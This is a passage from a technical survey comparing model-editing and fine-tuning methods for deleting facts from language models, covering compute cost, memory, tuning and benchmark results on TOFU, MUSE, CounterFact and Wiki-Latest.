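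The search always takes more compute than one epoch over a list of triples, but it can take less than one epoch over running text. With five copies of 15 tokens, the threshold is 1,250 tokens of text per fact, so the search takes less compute than an epoch over a novel if the operator extracts only one triple every few pages.

Meng and colleagues' timings are consistent with this. On the same 10,000 facts, a fine-tuning baseline that changed one layer of GPT-J in at most 25 steps took 0.48 hours, while the value search took 6.54 hours. Much of the difference may arise because the search handled one fact at a time. Each step on one short prompt reads billions of weights from memory but does little arithmetic with them. The searches are independent, so an operator can run many together and share each reading of the weights. Meng and colleagues point this out but didn't do it.

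### Measured times on one processor

Batorski and colleagues timed editing and training methods on a single H100, a much faster processor than the A6000. Their times, in minutes, leave out loading the model and evaluating the result:

| Method | TOFU, 200 questions | MUSE News | MUSE Books | WMDP biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0.7 | – | – | – |
| AlphaEdit | 0.6 | – | – | – |
| ZeroUnlearn | 0.6 | – | – | – |
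| GROM | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Gradient ascent | – | 18.0 | 26.7 | – |
| Gradient difference | 2.4 | 35.4 | 52.5 | 20.2 |
| SimNPO | 2.6 | 36.3 | 53.8 | 21.6 |
| NPO | 2.9 | 42.4 | 62.5 | 23.9 |
| Refusal, preference version | 3.3 | – | – | 23.9 |

The models have seven or eight billion parameters. Training ran for ten epochs on TOFU and MUSE and for 500 steps on WMDP.

The training formula predicts the ratios between these times well. On MUSE, the trained methods used gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by repeating the forward pass and raises the compute from $6N$ to $8N$ per token. If every step uses equal amounts of forget and retain text, gradient difference should take twice as long as gradient ascent, and NPO with a retain term 2.25 times as long. The measured ratios are 1.97 and 2.36 on the news articles, and 1.97 and 2.34 on the novels.

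The formula can only compare runs with the same number of epochs. When Batorski and colleagues deleted 400 TOFU questions from a one-billion-parameter model, NPO took 3.7 minutes and gradient difference took 0.8. NPO's extra pass through the original model can't account for a gap that large, so the two methods probably received different amounts of training.

GROM's running time doesn't grow with the length of the text because it samples a fixed number of keys. Every trained method took about 1.5 times as long on the novels as on the news articles, while GROM took 0.3 minutes on each. On the novels, GROM was about 200 times faster than NPO. On the 200 TOFU questions, where training is quick, it was only 1.6 times faster, and it was slower than the other editors.

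Batorski and colleagues attribute the variation in GROM's times to model size and the number of edited layers. These factors don't fully explain why 200 short questions took six times as long as the Harry Potter novels. Both models have about seven billion parameters, and GROM edited six layers in one and four in the other, which accounts for a factor of 1.5. The number of sampled keys probably also differed. An operator should therefore time GROM on the actual model and settings rather than assume it will take 0.3 minutes.

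### Seconds per fact, and why they disagree

Time per fact is the most useful figure for a method that processes facts one at a time. Lin and colleagues timed the whole closed-form ZeroUnlearn procedure on Llama 3.2 3B at about 0.04 hours for 10 facts and 3.35 to 3.82 hours for 1,000, depending on the dataset, or 12 to 14 seconds per fact. Batorski and colleagues reported 0.6 minutes for 200 questions with the same method on a larger model, or 0.18 seconds per fact.

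The last column of this table extrapolates each rate to 26,896 facts, the number of Wiki-Latest facts that GPT-2 XL has learned. No one has used these methods to delete that many facts from these models.

| Method | Model and processor | Seconds per fact | Extrapolated to 26,896 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | GPT-J, A6000 | 2.7 | 20 hours |
| MEMIT | Llama 2 7B, H100 | 0.21 | 1.6 hours |
| ZeroUnlearn | Llama 2 7B, H100 | 0.18 | 1.3 hours |
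| ZeroUnlearn | Llama 3.2 3B, processor not named | 12–14 | 90–103 hours |

The ZeroUnlearn rows only illustrate the arithmetic, since the closed-form version suits only small forget sets.

The two rates for ZeroUnlearn differ by a factor of about 70, so the difference must come from the implementation, the hardware or what the timer covered. In Lin and colleagues' measurements, the singular value decomposition that builds ZeroUnlearn's projector took less than 0.6 seconds even for 1,000 facts. Collecting keys from 100,000 Wikipedia entries takes the same time for any number of facts, and the whole run for 10 facts took only 2.4 minutes. Neither step can account for three hours, so the time must go into work repeated for every fact. Lin and colleagues attribute it to extracting keys and values and editing layer by layer. Their algorithm does the extraction inside the loop over layers, so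 it runs each fact's prompts again for each of the three layers it edits.

Batorski and colleagues' rate for MEMIT, 0.21 seconds per fact, is by contrast surprisingly fast. They gave all the editors the same value search and the same covariance, taken from GROM's retain data, but they say when the timer started and stopped only for GROM and the trained methods. If the search took 25 steps per fact, as in Meng and colleagues' work, each step would have about 8 milliseconds. Llama 2 7B's weights take up about 13 gigabytes in half precision, and an H100 needs roughly 8 milliseconds just to read them twice, once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass. Searching for one fact at a time would therefore leave no time for the rest of the edit. Batorski and colleagues probably searched for many values at once, used fewer steps, or found the values before starting the timer.

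For a first estimate, 2.7 seconds per fact is the safest of these rates for a model of about six billion parameters, because Meng and colleagues state what it includes. An operator can get a better estimate by timing the deletion of 100 facts on the actual hardware and scaling up, and timing the covariance computation separately.

### Knowledge washing

Wang and colleagues report no running times for knowledge washing. They ran each experiment on one of eight A6000 processors. The method starts from MEMIT's update, so it needs at least as much compute as MEMIT. At Meng and colleagues' rate, computing that update for the 40,182 facts in Wiki-Latest that GPT-J knows would take about 30 hours before the washing begins.

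The additional work is probably modest. Before editing each layer, the method tests which facts the model still outputs, using only forward passes to generate ten tokens per fact. The optimization then uses matrices whose size doesn't depend on the number of facts in the list. In GPT-J, one optimization step on one layer takes about $4\times10^{12}$ operations. A thousand steps on each of six layers would take as much compute as the value search for about 600 facts.

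### Memory

Editing needs memory for the model and a few large matrices. Meng and colleagues ran their GPT-J experiments on one A6000 GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory. For GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, they needed two GPUs, one for the model and one for the edit. Each covariance matrix for GPT-J holds 16,384² numbers, or about 1.1 gigabytes at four bytes per number, so the matrices for six layers take up 6.4 gigabytes. The operator can keep the matrices on disk and load one at a time.

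Lin and colleagues measured total memory use of 14.9 to 17.4 gigabytes for ZeroUnlearn on Llama 3.2 3B, with little change between 10 and 1,000 facts. The model's weights alone take about 13 gigabytes at four bytes each, which would account for most of the total.

Training all the weights with AdamW requires storing four numbers per weight: the weight, its gradient and two running averages. At two bytes per number, GPT-J needs 48 gigabytes, which fills an A6000 and leaves no room for intermediate results. At four bytes per number, it needs 96 gigabytes, more than the 80 on a standard H100. NPO also needs memory for a second copy of the model, unless training uses precomputed probabilities from the original model.

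Wang and colleagues trained GPT-J with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. This removes most of the memory needed for gradients and running averages, but the text still has to pass through the whole network, so the compute per token drops only from about $6N$ to $4N$. They ran gradient ascent for five epochs with LoRA on GPT-J, but for only one epoch with full training on GPT-2 XL, because LoRA usually takes longer to train. For the same text and model size, five epochs at $4N$ take more than three times as much compute as one at $6N$.

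### Tuning the settings

Published times cover one run with settings already chosen. If each method gets 27 trials, as in Dorna and colleagues' comparison, NPO on the Harry Potter novels would take 28 hours and GROM would take 8 minutes. Neither figure includes evaluation, which would account for most of GROM's total time.

GROM needs tuning. The retain weight that Batorski and colleagues chose ranges from 10 on MUSE News to 1,000 on WMDP. The weight on update size matters much less, since changing it a hundredfold moved the overall score by less than the difference between repeated runs. That leaves the retain weight, the edit strength and the choice of layers to search over.

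The operator can tune MEMIT's main setting, the weight $\lambda$ on old associations, without repeating the full 7.44-hour run each time. $\lambda$ affects only the solves, so the operator can save the values found by the search and reuse them. At Meng and colleagues' speeds, trying ten settings of $\lambda$ takes 15.5 hours with saved values and 74 hours without. Changing the highest edited layer requires a new search. With the training methods, the operator can save the model after every epoch and get several levels of forgetting from one run, but a new learning rate requires a new run.

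### Filtering facts and making triples

Testing which facts the model knows saves far more computation than it uses. For GPT-J, checking all 332,036 facts in Wiki-Latest takes about as much arithmetic as the value search for 1,800 facts, assuming 20 tokens per check. The check removes the 291,854 facts that GPT-J doesn't know, which saves about 190 hours of searching at Meng and colleagues' speed.

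Making the triples usable can take more compute than deleting them. Wang and colleagues rewrote a million triples with GPT-3.5-turbo, which took 25 requests for every fact that GPT-J turned out to contain. With a local seven-billion-parameter model and 100 tokens per request, the same job would take about $1.4\times10^{18}$ operations, as much as the value search for 31,000 facts. An operator could use less compute by filling simple templates such as "[subject] resides in", testing the model on those, and rewriting only the facts it completes correctly. This might miss some facts that the model gives only under more natural wording.

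## Results on tens to about a thousand facts

Four studies compared editing methods with training methods on the same forget sets of 20 to 1,000 facts. AlphaEdit did best in one study, but most of the training methods beat it in another. MEMIT's results vary the most. It severely damaged a model while deleting 40 facts in one study, but left a model fluent after deleting 1,000 in another.

### Forty real-world facts

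Li and colleagues took 40 of the 217 real-world questions that come with TOFU as the forget set and used the rest as the retain set. The editing methods used refusals such as "I don't know" as the new answers. The table gives ROUGE scores after the deletion. Before the deletion, Llama 2 7B scored 0.82 and Mistral 7B scored 0.86.

| Method | Llama 2: forget | Llama 2: retain | Mistral: forget | Mistral: retain |
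|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| Refusal fine-tuning | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 | 0.01 | – | – |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.66 |

On Llama 2, AlphaEdit clearly had the best combination of forgetting and retention of the five methods. On Mistral, gradient difference produced more forgetting but less retention than AlphaEdit. Each method was run at only one setting, so the two can't be compared at equal forgetting.

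Li and colleagues call the refusal method DPO, after direct preference optimization, but the loss in their appendix is the ordinary refusal loss with a retain term and contains no rejected answer. The preference version also lowers the probability of the true answer, so it might have caused more forgetting.

They also tested three editors that are less relevant to bulk deletion. ROME, the single-fact method that MEMIT extends, collapsed on both models. GRACE, which stores its edits in a codebook, deleted little, with a forget score of 0.65 on Llama 2. WISE had a forget score of 0.28 and a retain score of 0.76 on Llama 2, but it stores its edits in a side memory and leaves the main weights unchanged, so the facts are still in the model.

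AlphaEdit's lead over gradient difference shrank as the number of facts grew. With 80 facts on Llama 2, AlphaEdit scored 0.11 on the forget set and 0.75 on the retain set, while gradient difference scored 0.17 and 0.76. With 100 facts, gradient difference reached 0.00 and 0.78. This is likely because gradient difference draws one retain question for every forget question, so a longer forget set also means more training on the retain set. The same retain questions appear to be used for testing, which would further inflate its retain score.

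The results on a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, were weaker. AlphaEdit scored 0.52 on the forget set and 0.85 on the retain set, and refusal fine-tuning scored 0.45 and 0.62. Gradient difference deleted almost nothing, scoring 0.97 on the forget set and 0.94 on the retain set. Li and colleagues list a single learning rate for it, taken from work on older models, which may have been too low for this one.

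### The reversal on fine-tuned facts

On PISTOL's invented contracts, the training methods did better. These are the scores on Llama 2 after deleting 20 facts:

| Method | Forget | Retain |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Refusal fine-tuning | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| MEMIT | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Even gradient ascent kept more than two-thirds of the other contracts, while AlphaEdit lost three-quarters of them. Li and colleagues suggest that models store pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge differently, and that editing is better suited to pretrained knowledge.

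Their run with 40 facts suggests that the reversal may also be partly due to which data each method protected. AlphaEdit's retain score fell to 0.01, but the model still scored 0.73 on the real-world questions, so it had lost the contracts as a group without collapsing overall. The contracts resemble one another closely, so their keys probably do too, and AlphaEdit protects only the keys of general text. Gradient difference included the other contracts in its retain set, and its retain score was 0.80. If so, adding the keys of the retained contracts to AlphaEdit's protected set should help.

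Even with a retain set, the training methods sometimes lost knowledge they were meant to keep. Refusal fine-tuning also dropped to 0.01 on the retained contracts at 40 facts but scored 0.73 on the real-world questions, presumably because the model had learned to refuse any question about a contract. On Mistral this happened with only 20 facts.

### A thousand facts on newer models

Lin and colleagues deleted 1,000 facts at a time from three models, without first checking which ones the models knew. The table shows their results for Llama 3.2 3B. "True answer" measures how much of the forget set remains, and "neighbours" is accuracy on related prompts whose answers should not change. All figures except perplexity are percentages.

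| Method | CounterFact: true answer | CounterFact: neighbours | zsRE: true answer | zsRE: neighbours | Perplexity after CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 22.1 | 20.6 | 33.8 | 29.6 | 12.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | over 1,000 |
| MEMIT | 13.8 | 17.8 | 29.8 | 29.2 | 12.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 1.4 | 15.7 | 27.7 | 28.0 | 12.8 |
| ZeroUnlearn-GD | 0.0 | 12.4 | 25.3 | 25.3 | 13.1 |

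Lin and colleagues define the true-answer score as the mean probability that the model gives the true answer. Batorski and colleagues, who reused the released code, describe it as the percentage of prompts on which the model still predicts that answer. The CounterFact scores fit the second description, since each is a whole number of facts out of 1,000. If that description is right, the model knew only 221 of the facts before editing. Of those, 138 remained after MEMIT and 14 after AlphaEdit. The edits for the other 779 facts removed nothing that the test could detect, but they still changed the weights.

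On zsRE, both editors left most of the model's score intact. The scores do not correspond to whole numbers of facts, so the code probably averages over the tokens of each answer. A model can guess some of those tokens from the ones before them, so part of the remaining 25 to 30% may not reflect knowledge of the facts.

Deletion damaged neighbouring knowledge each time. On CounterFact, MEMIT lost 14% of the original accuracy on neighbours, AlphaEdit 24% and ZeroUnlearn-GD 40%, and the methods that lost more also forgot more of the target facts. ZeroUnlearn-GD removed the last 14 facts but lost 3.3 points more on neighbours than AlphaEdit, whose result would be better for many purposes.

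On CounterFact, MEMIT did much better on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, where it left 19% and 5% of the original score, than on Llama 3.2 3B, where it left 62%. Perplexity rose by no more than 3%. The Qwen3 result is reassuring because causal tracing on earlier Qwen models had suggested that MEMIT might edit the wrong part of them. On Qwen3, AlphaEdit left 3%, slightly less than MEMIT, but raised perplexity from 11.2 to 13.0.

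The closed-form version of ZeroUnlearn, which its developers recommend only for small forget sets, degraded slowly on Llama 3.2 3B. As the forget set grew from 50 to 1,000 CounterFact facts, the true-answer score rose from 0.4% to 6.7%, accuracy on neighbours fell from 14.9% to 12.2%, and perplexity rose from 13.1 to 14.3. Fluency fell less than one might expect from an update that can block a third of a layer's output directions.

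These experiments are a poor test of training methods. Lin and colleagues assume that the operator has only the forget set, so they ran gradient ascent without retain data. But their own method and the other recent editing methods used samples of ordinary text. They also didn't run gradient difference or NPO on 1,000 facts.

The comparison with NPO used 50 facts. On CounterFact, NPO left a true-answer score of 17.0% when it trained the same three layers that ZeroUnlearn edits and 16.4% when it trained the whole model, compared with 0.4% for ZeroUnlearn. But NPO's perplexity stayed at about 13 and its accuracy on neighbours was 18%, higher than ZeroUnlearn's 15%, so it had plenty of room for more training. On RWKU, a benchmark of real-world knowledge, whole-model NPO and ZeroUnlearn scored about the same at the easiest setting (35.9% and 35.7%, down from 39.7%). I would not conclude from this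 that editing beats a well-tuned NPO on 50 facts.

### Two hundred and four hundred questions about invented authors

Batorski and colleagues made the broadest comparison, on TOFU. They deleted 5% of the authors (200 questions) from Llama 2 7B and 10% (400 questions) from Llama 3.2 1B. In this table, forgetting is the average of three measures, based on ROUGE, answer probability and extraction strength. The combined score is the average of forgetting and utility.

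| Method | 5%: forgetting | 5%: utility | 5%: combined | 10%: forgetting | 10%: utility | 10%: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GROM | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Gradient difference | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| SimNPO | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| NPO | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
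| Refusal, preference version | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| ZeroUnlearn | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| MEMIT | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

MEMIT, AlphaEdit and ZeroUnlearn all have lower combined scores than NPO on both tasks. GROM has the highest score on both, but it leads the next method by only 0.02. Repeated runs of GROM on the 10% task differed by 0.006, so the lead is probably more than noise, although there is no such figure for the other methods. Using a harmonic mean would widen the lead slightly, to 0.76 against 0.71 on the 5% task and 0.72 against 0.68 on the 10% task.

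GROM needed very different edit strengths to reach these results, 1,000 on one task and 65 on the other. An operator can't reuse one model's setting on another.

The retrained model, which was never trained on the deleted authors, scores only 0.71 and 0.70. A method that scores higher has made the true answers less likely than they are under the retrained model. An operator may want that for hazardous material, but it doesn't bring the model closer to one trained without the data, so an average that rewards it is little help in deciding which of the top methods is best.

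The individual measures behind AlphaEdit's low score on the 5% task conflict. ROUGE fell to 0.06, which suggests nearly perfect forgetting, but extraction strength fell only from 0.95 to 0.92. Given the first few words of an answer, the model could still complete almost all of the rest, so the edit had mostly changed how the answers began. Li and colleagues judged AlphaEdit mainly by ROUGE, on the same model, so its good result on the 40 real-world facts may partly reflect changed openings rather than forgetting.

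TOFU is also an awkward test for editors that read their key at the subject, because the 20 questions about each author share nearly the same key. In the experiments of *MEMIT-Merge* (2025), MEMIT's success rate fell sharply with a batch of just two facts that shared a subject, but not with 100 facts about different subjects. Those experiments inserted new answers, and the conflict between facts that share a key should be milder in deletion.

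Batorski and colleagues also ran GROM on Lin and colleagues' own test, which uses 50 zsRE facts. On Llama 3.2 3B, GROM lowered the true-answer score from 32.8% to 3.5%, while ZeroUnlearn lowered it only to 27.9%. Accuracy on neighbours stayed at 28%.

However, the version of GROM in this test changed only the network's last matrix, which turns the final vector into token scores, and left the MLP layers unchanged. Anyone with the original model could copy that matrix back and recover every fact, so the edit only suppresses the facts in the output.

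### One-word and sentence-length targets

An editing method needs a new answer for each deleted fact, and the choice of answer can determine whether the model remains usable. Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested three kinds of answer with Llama 2 7B on the 400 questions of TOFU's 10% task: the single word "dummy", a false answer in a full sentence, and an evasive sentence that GPT-4 wrote for each question.

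With "dummy", 98.5% of ROME's edits succeeded. The edited model's forget quality was 0.12, above the usual threshold of 0.05. None of the four training methods in the comparison reached that threshold. But the edited model's utility was 0.15, compared with 0.59 for gradient difference and 0.61 for a retrained model, and it answered by repeating "dummy".

After ROME edits with either kind of sentence, the model produced gibberish. Only 5% of the edits to false answers succeeded, and 9% of the edits to evasive ones. Hossain and Kagal tried other learning rates and limits on the size of the edit, but neither repaired the model.

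This could be due to length or to repetition, because "dummy" was both short and the same for all 400 questions, while every sentence was different. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects. An operator deleting facts can avoid both problems by using one short answer throughout.

### Why MEMIT collapsed on 40 facts and not on 1,000

MEMIT's retain score was 0.01 after 40 edits in Li and colleagues' tests, but perplexity barely changed after 1,000 edits in Lin and colleagues' tests. Weak edits can't fully explain this difference. In Lin and colleagues' tests, MEMIT left most of the known facts in Llama 3.2 3B, but it cut Qwen3 4B's CounterFact score by 95% and that model remained fluent.

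**Model family.** The model family alone does not explain the collapse, because MEMIT has made more edits to Llama 2 models without causing one. In *WikiBigEdit* (2025), a benchmark of factual updates, Llama 2 models remained stable when MEMIT applied 10,000 edits at once, though they were less accurate on the updates than before editing. Batorski and colleagues used MEMIT on Llama 2 7B for 200 TOFU questions, five times as many as in the collapsed run, and the model kept a utility of 0.53.

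Li and colleagues' small covariance sample of 1,000 texts may have contributed to the collapse, but I doubt that it was the main cause. AlphaEdit used the same number and didn't collapse, while ROME used the software's default and did. The sample also isn't hopelessly small, since 1,000 texts of 500 tokens each give half a million keys, or about 45 for every entry in a Llama 2 7B key. Its effect remains uncertain because nobody has varied the sample size alone in this set-up.

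**Refusals as targets.** There is better evidence that using refusals as targets adds to the damage. Li and colleagues also had the model write a refusal for each question that named its subject. After 20 MEMIT edits, the retain score was 0.21 with stock refusals and 0.05 with these tailored ones. Together with Hossain and Kagal's results for ROME, this shows that the target affects how much damage an edit does. A short refusal seems harmless in itself, since Lin and colleagues got nearly the same results with ZeroUnlearn whether the target was an end-of-text token, "I don't know." or "Hello." The target can't explain all the damage, because the model lost most of its utility under ROME even with "dummy" as the target.

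**One edit at a time.** MEMIT's formula accounts for all the forget keys in a batch together. If an operator applies the edits separately, each one ignores the others. Suppose 40 forget keys lie along one direction where the old keys have a total weight of 5, and the target is zero. A single batch in one layer leaves $5/45$ of the output along that direction, or 11%. Forty separate edits each leave $5/6$ of what was there, and

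$$(5/6)^{40} \approx 0.0007,$$

so less than 0.1% remains. Any other text that uses the direction loses just as much.

Other studies confirm that separate edits can destroy a model. MEMIT collapsed after about 250 edits in the main experiments of *WikiBigEdit*, and its performance declined after about 100 in *Editing Large Language Models* (2023). In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), it worked best with all the edits in one batch and got sharply worse as the batches got smaller.

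One result points the other way. *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (2024) compared batch sizes for single-layer edits to Llama 3. One batch of 4,096 facts did worse than a series of smaller batches, and 1,024 was the best size. This is evidence against very large batches, but it gives little reason to edit 40 facts separately.

Li and colleagues give no batch size, so it is not established that they applied MEMIT as a series of separate edits, but the evidence is consistent with that. They attribute the failure to long sequences of edits. MEMIT's damage was also close to that of ROME, which can only edit one fact at a time. The retain scores were 0.21 and 0.27 after 20 facts, and 0.01 and 0.04 after 40. AlphaEdit, which protects the keys of earlier edits, withstood the same procedure.

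Forty is early for a collapse. In the closest comparison, *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024), nearly all editing methods broke their models within 60 separate edits, but on a set of especially hard facts. My best guess is that separate edits and refusal targets both contributed to the collapse.

### Repairing MEMIT by merging questions

Li and colleagues found a remedy that works only for deletion. Since every question can have the same refusal, they joined several questions into one prompt and gave MEMIT a single refusal as the target. They call this *query merging*. The results are for 80 facts on Llama 2 7B:

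| Questions per prompt | Edits | Forget | Retain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.59 | 0.83 |

With four or five questions merged into each prompt, MEMIT did about as well as AlphaEdit on the same 80 facts. Merging more questions damaged the model less but also deleted less.

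Fewer edits do less damage, again as one would expect if the edits were separate. But the number of edits can't be the only factor, because the retain score was 0.71 after 20 merged edits and 0.21 after 20 ordinary ones.

It is also unclear how the merged edits delete so much. MEMIT normally takes one key from each prompt, so an edit that merges four questions should directly target only one of their subjects. The other three would have to be deleted through overlap with that subject, which should also damage the model's answers to the retain questions. Li and colleagues don't say which token they used as the subject of a merged prompt, or whether they tested the 80 questions separately afterwards. If they tested them in merged form, the scores would overstate the deletion.

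A cleaner experiment would run the original 40 questions through MEMIT in one batch, once with the refusals and once with an end-of-text token, and then repeat both runs with separate edits. Forty edits take a few minutes, so an operator who plans to use MEMIT on a new model can run this experiment before editing a longer list.

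## Results on tens of thousands of facts and on whole books

To test knowledge washing, Wang and colleagues ran what seems to be the largest comparison of editing and training on individual facts. They used each of seven methods to try to delete all the Wiki-Latest facts that each model had learned, 26,896 for GPT-2 XL and 40,182 for GPT-J. Most of the evidence on long texts comes from MUSE's news articles and Harry Potter novels.

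### Deleting 26,896 and 40,182 facts

MEMIT and knowledge washing change a few matrices. The other five methods train the model:

- Gradient ascent raises the loss on whole sentences, such as "James Gobbo resides in Toorak".
- SeUL (selective unlearning) also uses gradient ascent, but only on the answer, "Toorak".
- Empty-answer fine-tuning trains the model to continue "James Gobbo resides in" with the end-of-text token. It is the closest of the seven to refusal fine-tuning.
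- ME-FT (model editing by fine-tuning) has the same target but adds unrelated sentences to the training data.
- Who's Harry Potter trains a copy of the model to know the facts even better, then trains the original to move away from the copy's predictions.

The table shows the share of known facts that each model still produced, its average score on three general tasks, and its perplexity on the passages from one of those tasks. A destroyed model has an average score of about 0.17.

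| Method | GPT-2 XL: facts left | Tasks | Perplexity | GPT-J: facts left | Tasks | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 100% | 0.511 | 10.6 | 100% | 0.656 | 4.1 |
| MEMIT | 29.7% | 0.503 | 11.4 | 25.4% | 0.644 | 4.3 |
| Knowledge washing | 19.3% | 0.483 | 13.3 | 13.9% | 0.632 | 4.8 |
| Empty-answer fine-tuning | 4.5% | 0.331 | 251 | 1.6% | 0.487 | 13.0 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 46.7% | 0.291 | 254 | 0.1% | 0.173 | over 10¹⁰ |
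| ME-FT | 0% | 0.198 | over 10¹⁰ | 0% | 0.172 | over 10¹⁰ |
| Gradient ascent | 0% | 0.168 | over 10¹⁰ | 0% | 0.167 | over 10¹⁰ |
| SeUL | 0% | 0.165 | over 10¹⁰ | 0.04% | 0.170 | over 10¹⁰ |

Only MEMIT and knowledge washing kept GPT-2 XL and GPT-J close to their original state, but neither deleted all the facts. GPT-2 XL still produced about 8,000 of them after MEMIT and 5,200 after knowledge washing. For GPT-J, the counts were about 10,200 and 5,600.

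Knowledge washing deleted more than MEMIT but also did more damage. On GPT-2 XL, MEMIT moved the model about 2% of the way from intact to destroyed, and knowledge washing moved it about 8%. Most of that 8% came from a drop in accuracy at predicting a passage's last word, from 51% to 47%. On a sample of 1,000 educational web pages, perplexity rose by 6% after MEMIT and 9% after knowledge washing. The F1 score on 1,000 unrelated Wikipedia facts had little room to fall. It started at 0.085 and dropped to 0.075 after MEMIT and 0.074 after knowledge washing.

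We can't conclude from these figures that knowledge washing is the better method, because they don't compare the two at equal forgetting. Lowering $\lambda$, MEMIT's weight on old associations, would also delete more facts and reduce utility further. Wang and colleagues report only one value of $\lambda$ for this list, so we don't know how much utility MEMIT would have kept with 19% of the facts left.

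Neither type of method reliably produces a sensible new answer. For the prompt "Yago Fernando da Silva speaks and writes", GPT-2 XL answered "English" after MEMIT and "iban chat" after knowledge washing. After SeUL, it repeated the word "synonymous".

### Why training destroyed the models

The length of the list only partly explains these collapses. Gradient ascent had already reduced GPT-2 XL's task average to 0.24 when the forget set held only the 1,212 known facts from zsRE. Gradient ascent had no retain set, so its collapse repeats what smaller experiments found and adds little about deleting tens of thousands of facts.

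SeUL worked on the short list, zsRE, where 9.6% of the facts remained in GPT-2 XL and the task average was 0.491. It deleted all 3,680 known facts from CounterFact, but the task average fell to 0.356, and on Wiki-Latest the model collapsed.

SeUL trained for three epochs on every list with a fixed batch size, so Wiki-Latest received 22 times as many gradient steps as zsRE. Gradient ascent doesn't slow down as the model forgets, so a schedule that works for a thousand facts can destroy the model on a longer list. Wang and colleagues don't report results from earlier in the run, when the model might have lost many of the facts and still been usable.

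On GPT-J, SeUL left 74% of the zsRE facts and 54% of the CounterFact facts in place, with almost no loss on the general tasks, but it destroyed the model on Wiki-Latest. There may be a useful amount of training between these extremes, but nobody looked for it. ME-FT had a similar problem, as Wang and colleagues reused its CounterFact settings for Wiki-Latest and changed only the data.

Empty-answer fine-tuning did much better than the other training methods. On CounterFact with GPT-2 XL, it beat MEMIT on both measures, leaving 17.8% of the facts and a task average of 0.503, compared with MEMIT's 19.3% and 0.498. On Wiki-Latest, five epochs without a retain set deleted nearly all the facts from GPT-J and left its task performance about two-thirds of the way from that of a destroyed model to that of an intact one. Fewer epochs and some retain data might have made the method competitive with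 the editors, so the experiment is weak evidence that training can't handle a list of this length.

### Does MEMIT leave more facts as the list grows?

MEMIT left a larger share of the facts on each longer list:

| | zsRE | CounterFact | Wiki-Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL: known facts | 1,212 | 3,680 | 26,896 |
| Left by MEMIT | 4.6% | 19.3% | 29.7% |
| MEMIT's $\lambda$ | 20,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
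| GPT-J: known facts | 1,951 | 5,702 | 40,182 |
| Left by MEMIT | 5.5% | 20.6% | 25.4% |
| MEMIT's $\lambda$ | 50,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The dataset changes along with the list length, and $\lambda$ sometimes changes too, so these results don't isolate the effect of length. Part of the rise from 19.3% to 29.7% on GPT-2 XL probably comes from raising $\lambda$ fivefold, since a higher $\lambda$ leaves more of the forget set in place.

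Two comparisons keep $\lambda$ fixed. On GPT-2 XL, CounterFact has three times as many known facts as zsRE, and MEMIT left four times as large a share of them undeleted. On GPT-J, Wiki-Latest has seven times as many known facts as CounterFact, but the undeleted share rose by less than a quarter. This suggests that the kind of fact matters more than the number of facts.

MEMIT's formula doesn't determine how the number of facts affects deletion. A longer list strengthens the update along the directions its keys share, but once the facts outnumber the independent key directions, one matrix can't meet every target exactly. Deleting random samples of 1,000, 5,000 and 25,000 Wiki-Latest facts would separate the effect of list length from that of the dataset. Each sample would need to be tested at several values of $\lambda$ so that the results could be compared at equal utility.

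### Gaps and inconsistencies in the experiment

The main and appendix tables report different results for knowledge washing on GPT-J. The main table shows 0% of zsRE facts and 3.1% of CounterFact facts left, while the appendix shows 4.5% and 8.6%. MEMIT left 5.5% of the zsRE facts, so by the appendix figures knowledge washing removed only one percentage point more of them, and its task average was lower than MEMIT's (0.647 against 0.657).

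For both datasets, the task averages in the two tables agree. The main table may therefore combine forgetting scores from one run with utility scores from another, which would make the method look better than it was in either run. For Wiki-Latest, the main table gives a utility score of 0.639, but the three task scores in the appendix average 0.632. The 0.639 looks like a copying error, since it is exactly the CounterFact average.

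Wang and colleagues also tested the models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, to see whether deletion harmed reasoning. Before deletion, GPT-2 XL solved 2.1% of the problems and GPT-J solved 4.3%. After the Wiki-Latest deletion, every score was within about one standard error of its starting value. These models solved so few problems to begin with that the test can't show whether deletion would harm a model that reasons well.

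GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and GPT-J from 2021. The comparison also omits NPO, gradient difference and modern refusal training, the methods an operator would most likely choose today.

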